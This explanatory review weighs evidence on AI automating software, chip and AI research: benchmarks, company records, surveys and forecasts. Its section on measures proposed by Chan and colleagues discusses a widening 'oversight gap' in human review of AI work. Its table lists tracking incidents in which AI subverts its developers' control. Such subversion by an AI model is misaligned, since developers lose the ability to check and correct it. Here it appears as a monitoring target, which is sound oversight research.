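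METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Earlier that month, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable result, based mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

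The results were much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is directly relevant to alignment research, where Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the bottleneck. It also fits the *TASTE* study, in which most models could barely predict which research proposals experts would prefer. But METR's own staff judged the tests, and people in other fields might have found some useful.

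METR's measurements are the strongest evidence here of a trend, because they show successive models succeeding at longer tasks. They cover checkable work, mostly software, so a chip company can reasonably infer that agents will get better at writing its kernels and scripts. The inference is weaker for floorplans and weaker still for architecture.

### Mathematics, proteins and optical chips

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. That figure includes partial progress, so the share the model solved outright must be lower.

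The mathematics was harder than the chip tasks in that the research problems had no known solutions, whereas every *AIChipBench* task had a reference design that passed all the tests. A 9% success rate on the research problems is therefore more impressive than a 25% rate on circuits that somebody has already built.

Mathematics also has an unusually good way to check results. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but nobody has to search each step for a mistake. For the other papers, mathematicians have to read the argument. Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing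 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Protein designs are tested in laboratory experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes proteins meant to bind to five targets, and tests found signs of binding for all five. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That rate is useful if a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, 20 attempts at one target would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one that binds. Binding is only an early step towards a drug. The results also weren't due to the general model alone, because specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

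Agents have reached much higher rates in a field closer to chip design. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), they designed physical devices, mostly optical circuits that carry light instead of electrical signals. Of 176 submitted designs, 107 passed every check, and GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for all 16 tasks. All 110 submissions passed when the task was to reimplement an existing design. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 31 out of 100 on Nova-Silicon's floorplan. The first result measures whether a design is valid and the second how good it is, but together they show how hard it is to predict the success rate on a particular engineering job from the model's name.

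The totals make it hard to dismiss the chip ports as a lucky match between one tool and one task. General-purpose models now get results in mathematics, biology, optics and chip software. Each of these fields has a way to reject bad attempts, such as a proof checker, a laboratory test or a set of design rules. So far, success has spread to new subjects much faster than to work that is hard to check.

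## Records of deployed use: output, bottlenecks and jobs

A company's records show whether a colleague accepted an agent's work, how long that took and whether someone later had to undo it, none of which a benchmark's automatic score measures. The records also cover tasks with vague instructions and no automatic score.

Records are much weaker evidence about causes. Researchers running a trial decide who gets to use AI, but in a company, productive people may adopt it first, managers may set new targets at the same time, and better models come out every few months. Any of these could explain a rise in output. The best records come from software, where every change to the code has a recorded author and date.

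### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

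By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as created by AI. The increase was just as large among developers who had been there in both periods, so it didn't come from hiring more productive people.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28, a rise of 40%, while those coworkers' output rises by 25%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12, or a 12% increase. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects everyone equally, such as a holiday or the new target.

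Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Together, these two effects implied that output in April 2026 was 1.46 times its old level. The rest of the doubling reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the method can't identify its cause. It might have come from better models, automated code review or pressure to meet the target. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

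The true effect could be smaller than the lower figure. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also found that the heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

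The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The developers were producing more code, but these checks don't establish that the code was worth writing.

The company was an unusually good place to use AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects. Over nine months, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect might be zero. This could help explain why an earlier trial found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI on mature projects. Chip teams usually start from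 an existing design, so the figure for older code may be the better guide to their work.

### Who reviews all this code?

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, on average.

The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-created took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by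 the same author in the same month.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, although reversals per developer rose because developers made many more changes. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking for problems. He and colleagues had no data on product failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

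Public AI projects show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined repositories from 224 organisations, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use by the end of the period. People reviewed AI-assisted changes somewhat less often than others, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The gap was much larger for "fleet operators", the developers with the most automated work. In the full sample, their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

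### From written code to released software

Finished software doesn't necessarily increase as much as the amount of code written. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

If activity rises to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, developers do more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra coding may make releases bigger, which a count of releases doesn't measure. Some may go into abandoned experiments or repairs to other AI-written code. Before a release, somebody also has to decide what to include, combine the changes, test the whole program and fix what breaks. If those steps take as long as before, they limit how often a team can release. By Amdahl's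 law, the two figures would fit a process in which coding used to take about 36% of the time.

Downloads are tied even less directly to coding, because they depend on how many people want the program. Users don't have more time to try apps just because more are released. The lack of growth in downloads is therefore weak evidence that the new software is worse, but it suggests that much of the extra code has not yet reached anyone.

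Security work has a similar backlog. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other organisations' software. In November 2026, a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported these figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

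The 4% is a poor measure of how good the AI is at finding flaws, because for now AI finds them much faster than maintainers can fix them. For each flaw, a maintainer has to confirm it is real, write a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything else and release a new version. Maintainers may also not have got to the most recent reports yet, and the ledger may not include every fix. Agents can help with patches too, so the share could rise quickly if maintainers trust them.

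### What AI companies disclose about themselves

We might expect the companies that build AI to automate their own work first. AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code by October 2024, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), and Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% from early 2026. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand "almost all their coding" to AI.

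The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure the share of work it automates. If AI writes half the lines but engineers still spend most of their week deciding what to build and checking the result, AI has automated far less than half of the work. AI may also write longer code than a person would. And engineers still reviewed and accepted the code counted in the 2024 figure.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by a small team from METR, the organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can finish. Between August and October 2026, the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing use, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. They were confident that faster growth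 in computing wasn't the reason, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times the previous one.

The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when one includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

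A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic's progress in late 2025 benefited from using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount, to about twice its earlier rate, when it introduced such models in 2024. Agents were then too weak to have helped much. METR's estimate allows for some of this, since it gives other factors a larger role in late 2025 than in the current acceleration. But with so much evidence withheld, the 80% figure can't settle which explanation is right.

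If METR is right, the result also bears on how much AI can speed up research before computing becomes the bottleneck, as test machines already have at AMD. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without faster growth in computing counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps. The doubling does not rule out a limit at several times today's pace.

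METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined years of public records of algorithmic improvements on seven problems, including training a small language model quickly, compressing text and playing chess by computer. AI had contributed to improvements on at least two of the problems, but progress had not clearly accelerated on any of them, unlike the discovery of security flaws and mathematical results. AI companies may keep their best methods secret, so the public records could miss faster progress inside those companies.

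### The break in OpenAI's training record

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that could show such an acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Log-perplexity, or loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it after pretraining, on a fixed sample of its own code.

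Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls more in nine months (about 0.12) than it did in three years at the old rate (less than 0.07). The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

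Either AI assistance or a backlog of human research could have caused the break. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then used computing power that it could have used earlier. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

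The results for individual models partly support gw's account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was unusually large. OpenAI could therefore reach that level before the break by training a model of that size, and part of the recent fall only made up lost ground. That doesn't explain the further improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2.

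Better training data is another possible explanation for OpenAI's gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards. If the result holds for large models, much of OpenAI's gain may have come from better data, which AI could also have helped to prepare. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's would also predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily improving as much at other things.

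The measurement may exaggerate the break. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens are harder to predict. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they are, and the early line would be too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small.

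Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. This is how OpenAI's models could improve so much between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed.

The record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but poor evidence that AI caused the improvement. The next year should help distinguish the explanations. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the fall should slow once the company has used up the old research and spare computing. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the fall should continue or speed up, even without unusual growth in computing.

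### Measures designed for the purpose

Loss and shares of code are convenient to report, but companies did not design them to measure automation. Chan and colleagues, who work mainly at the research institute GovAI and the University of Oxford, propose 14 measures designed to track how far AI automates AI research and what follows from it. They want companies to record these:

| What to find out | Easiest to start with | More work |
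|---|---|---|
| Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research | Tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys | Randomised trials comparing people and AI |
| How much of the research AI does | Number of researchers, use of computing, share of spending that goes to capital instead of labour | Records of how researchers spend their time |
| Whether people still oversee the research | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, lists of what AI has permission to do, researchers' time | Incidents in which AI subverts its developers' control, and reviews of which errors got past human checks |

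Chan and colleagues are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap if researchers use the time they save to check results, or if agents keep better logs than people do. It can widen the gap if agents produce experiments faster than anyone can review them, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. At He and colleagues' company, written human comments became less common as the amount of code tripled. A similar pattern in AI research would be a warning sign even if nobody had found more errors.

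No single measure is reliable. The share of spending that goes to computing, for instance, could rise because chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. They would be very concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects.

The main obstacle is that companies hold most of the data and have commercial reasons to keep it secret, as Anthropic's redactions show. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures in confidence and publish industry totals. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. These proposals are sensible, but industry totals would hide a single company that is far ahead, which may be the one people most want to know about.

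### Do more chips work first time?

Siemens EDA's verification survey measures how often whole chip projects achieve first-silicon success and how often they finish on time. First-silicon success fell from 14.4% of custom chip projects in 2024 to 5% in 2026. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the 2024 figure was already the lowest in more than twenty years. Most projects in the 2026 survey were behind schedule, according to Siemens EDA. In an earlier edition, which SemiWiki summarised, 66% of custom chip projects finished late.

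AI use is nevertheless widespread. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of respondents to the 2026 survey used AI in verification beyond trials and pilot projects, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated across their verification work. The main uses were finding the causes of bugs, writing tests, and analysing how much of a design the tests cover. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine learning and optimisation, so the share using agents may be much smaller. The main obstacles, which did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and lack of trust.

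The decline in the 2026 results does not show that AI makes chips worse. A leading-edge chip can take up to three years to develop, so engineers did much of the work behind those results before agents could help much. Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands also now design chips they used to buy, and Siemens found the decline especially large among them. A growing share of newcomers would lower the average even if no team got worse. Teams with better tools may also attempt harder chips.

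The survey shows that by 2026 AI had not made chip projects in general likely to finish on time or to produce a working chip on the first attempt. If agents are transforming chip design, both rates should start to improve over the next few surveys, or companies should be able to design much more complicated chips with the same staff.

### What earlier design software did to engineers' jobs

Chip design has been through large waves of automation before. In the early 1980s, engineers still drew many circuits gate by gate. Logic synthesis software, which became common from the late 1980s, let them describe a circuit's behaviour in RTL and then chose the gates for them. A few lines of code could replace hundreds of hand-drawn gates. Placement and routing software automated much of the layout.

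In the 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by about 58% a year, while a designer's output was growing by only about 21%. If both trends had continued, the design labour needed per chip would have risen by about 31% a year (1.58 / 1.21 = 1.31). Companies avoided much of that increase by reusing blocks from earlier chips or buying them from other firms.

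The number of engineers rose despite the automation. Siemens reports that demand for design engineers on custom chips grew by about 3% a year between 2007 and 2020, or nearly 50% in total. Much of the new work was in verification, because larger chips can fail in more ways. Siemens also reports that by 2018 the average project had slightly more verification engineers than design engineers at peak staffing, a significant change since 2007. The edition of the Siemens report that SemiWiki summarised put both numbers at about 12, and design engineers spent 49% of their time on verification.

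This is the pattern Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, in which automation makes a product cheaper and creates new tasks for people. It gives some reason to doubt that agents will soon reduce the number of chip engineers. But synthesis software could not write RTL or verify it, so the new work had to go to people. The vendors now sell agents for both tasks. If those agents become reliable, the next increase in verification work may create far fewer jobs than the last one.

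### Employment and the business cycle

In He and colleagues' data, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their old level and pull requests per active developer to 2.09 times, which implies that the number of people contributing code grew by nearly half. Some of the new contributors were probably existing staff, since managers increased their coding more than anyone else. Still, the company doubled output per developer without reducing the number of people who wrote code. It may have been expanding anyway, and a company with less work to do could have reduced that number.

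Some companies have changed their staffing rules before AI could do the jobs affected. Shopify's chief executive told staff in 2025 to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone for it, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who refused to adopt AI tools. These decisions affect employment directly, but they are better evidence of what managers expect from AI than of what it can do.

National figures for software jobs are hard to interpret. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. A fall in the number of programmers since then could reflect any of these.

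One way to separate the effects of AI from those of expensive borrowing is to compare workers within the same company. If a company cuts staff because borrowing has become expensive, the cuts should affect both jobs that AI can do and jobs that it can't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and removed such company-wide changes. It found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

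The comparison accounts well for a downturn that affects a whole company, but less well for one that affects particular jobs. A company that hired too many young programmers in 2021 might stop hiring them while continuing to hire other young staff, even without AI. The data also end in mid-2025, before agents could take on the long tasks they do now. The study is decent evidence that AI had begun to reduce openings for beginners, but it can't show how agents have affected employment in 2026.

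Demand for AI chips is very high and more companies are designing their own, so employers may need more chip engineers even if agents take over a good part of each project. Rising headcount would then hide automation's effect on jobs, whereas a weak market for programmers can make that effect look larger than it is.

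## Surveys and forecasts: who expects what, and why

Records only describe work that people and agents have finished, so researchers have polled the public, AI company staff and experienced forecasters about what may come next. The answers differ by decades, partly because the questions describe very different events.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and a large sample of Americans mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

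The discovery was one of eight tasks, starting with everyday emails. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it, according to 박's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030, and weighted their answers to match the US population. Anthropic's internal poll drew 1,334 unweighted replies from all departments.

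The two polls also handled uncertainty differently. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did so, depending on the question. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Sacher and colleagues excluded the public's "don't know" answers. Including them would have lowered the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Answer options can affect results considerably. When a Pew survey on attitudes to AI offered a middle answer, 37% of Americans chose it (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). But a difference of 52 points is far too large for the answer options to explain.

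The 91% is the share of employees who answered yes, not the probability they assigned to such a discovery. All of them could answer yes if each thought the chance was 55%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's figure had risen to 44%.

Anthropic's staff and US workers differ just as widely about their own jobs. Sacher and colleagues found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could take over at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers think the same about theirs. Yet in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about AI rather than about how labour markets work.

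Sacher and colleagues, including Charles Jones, the economist who has written about weak links, also fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. These results depend on the model's assumptions as well as the answers.

### Inside knowledge and interest

Anthropic's staff may expect more because they can use models before release and work in a company that has reorganised itself around agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

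Inside knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups largely agree about what AI can already do. They differ about the next four years, which nobody has inside knowledge of. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at AI companies. Staff have a financial interest too, since Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

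People with a stake in AI don't always make optimistic predictions. About 1,337 employees of the main Western AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, the statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Asking for help in slowing down is an unusual way to promote a product, though it also signals to investors that the product is powerful. The staff poll and the statement are good evidence that people who build AI sincerely expect a great deal from it. They would be better evidence about the future if the same people had published earlier forecasts that could be checked.

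### A panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute does keep such a record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the institute's panel includes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, as well as superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events. The institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

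The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines the AI as a system that is on sale and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does.

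The experts' median answer was an 80% chance of AGI this century. If it does arrive by then, their median answers gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year, on the same assumption, was 2047. Without that assumption, an expert who gave all the median answers would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and wouldn't reach even odds until the late 2050s.

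We can infer very little about chip design or alignment research from the panel's date. Under this definition, one occupation that can't be automated is enough to delay AGI, so agents could take over most of a verification engineer's tasks decades before that date. Panellists also have to predict what their fellow panellists will agree on. Critics had already objected to how the institute's first report on the panel presented another question of this kind, and the institute had to revise the report, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

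Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on scored tasks. In the spring survey, experts expected the best model to have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, meaning it would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person that long. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters were further off about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

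Two misses are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of the institute's many forecasts, but they are a good reason to expect scored software work and mathematics to advance faster than the panel predicts. They are a much weaker reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, because that date depends on the occupations where AI improves most slowly. The experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose only slightly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity.

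### Clark's case for 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a narrower milestone and expects it much sooner. In a 2026 essay in his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, he gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and a 30% chance for 2027.

Clark concedes that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the fact that so many of them have moved together:

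| Test | What the AI does | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduces published studies from their code and data | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Enters machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Speeds up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
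| METR's time horizon | Completes mostly software tasks | 4 minutes (2023) | About 12 hours (2026) |

A person would need four to eight hours to get a fourfold speedup on Anthropic's training task. Clark adds that companies such as Meta now use language models to write kernels for their own systems, and that Anthropic's agents beat a human baseline on an alignment problem.

Clark also thinks that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it, or run variations of earlier experiments. Agents are already good at this kind of work, so even fairly uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly than AI that has original ideas. Because he doubts AI's creativity, Clark doesn't expect the change by 2027.

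### How many pieces of evidence are there?

Clark's strands of evidence are not independent, because the same few models produced nearly all the recent results. When a company releases a better model, its scores for kernels, competitions and alignment experiments all tend to rise at once. Statisticians have a formula for how much information n measurements carry when each pair has a correlation of ρ:

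effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With six strands and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 6 / 5, or 1.2. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but with any high correlation, six rising curves provide little more evidence than one.

This damages the argument less than one might expect, because the obvious common cause is that general-purpose models are getting better at many things at once, which is what Clark's argument depends on. Clark also reports that in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete a set of tasks with a four-legged robot. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of them in under ten minutes, although Anthropic had made no particular effort to improve its models at robotics.

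A more serious problem is that every strand of evidence comes from scored tasks. Clark acknowledges this for kernels, whose results are unusually easy to verify, but it also applies to the rest of the table. Ten more benchmarks like these would make it more certain that agents can do scored engineering, but would add almost no evidence about whether they can choose a research direction.

Agents also lag on one of the tests closest to the whole job. PostTrainBench measures how well they can turn a small model that has only been pretrained into a useful one. In April 2026, the best agents scored 25–28%, while the developers' own versions of those models scored 51%.

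An experiment that Clark describes in *Import AI 457* bears on whether uncreative AI can keep improving itself. The company Prime Intellect had two agents search for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. After about 10,000 training runs, both had beaten the human baseline, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving. They also kept adding components and rarely tested whether they could remove any. Prime Intellect calls its experiments rough and regards the results as a lower bound. Even so, the results suggest that automated engineering may stall without new human ideas.

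Clark's 60% estimate is hard to justify from the benchmarks alone. They are strong evidence that AI will do nearly all the engineering in AI research by 2028, but the estimate also depends on his view that research needs few original ideas, or that models will soon have them.

### The growing chasm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of what Clark says about the present. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, call it transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They also expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves, so the speed of adaptation will determine how fast AI changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as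 Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

Their example of a bottleneck is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such limits as permanent, and want to know how to make drug testing faster.

Their main evidence for the chasm is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, a team that includes all three of them. The team found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for its own use of Claude, and additional credits for GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed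 what the agent wrote.

The agent did all the engineering without help, but both of its papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed directions much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agent responded by adding caveats to its findings instead of redesigning the experiments. When the researchers repeated one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

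The experiment is small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on work that the agent had six days to do, and no human researcher attempted the question under the same limits. But the agent left half its budget unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain its poor results, and bias alone is unlikely to explain the low scores. Clark calls the result a "somewhat bearish signal" for anyone who expects AI to improve itself soon.

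### Results that count against the chasm

The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics, where work on open problems was supposed to require creativity. Clark's essay in the spring could cite little more than a project in which a Gemini model attempted about 700 open problems and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians found interesting. By the time of *Import AI 467*, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, several of them of broad interest. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts followed in October.

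MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, is a similar case in software. An agent can run a program but can't see its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way, so it must work out the structure of the entire program itself. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251, and METR and Epoch AI estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run earned a perfect score.

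Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can correctly reply that all these results are easy to verify and that people chose the problems. But if verifiable work includes famous mathematical problems and programs that take months to write, agents can do much of what skilled engineers do without being able to handle open-ended work. The claim about open-ended work has held up better, since models did poorly at designing evaluations in METR's November tests and at judging research proposals in the *TASTE* study.

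The claim that the speed of automation depends on how quickly organisations change is persuasive for hospitals and government departments, but less so for AI companies. Anthropic changed how it works within months. Wilmers and colleagues report more code per person, more sales per salesperson and fewer junior positions among technical hires at Anthropic. Clark's prediction requires only one or two such companies to reorganise, and they have strong reasons to do so quickly.

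Even there, people have become the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise. A chip company also has to wait for its manufacturer, no matter how fast it reorganises.

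### Disagreements about words and about facts

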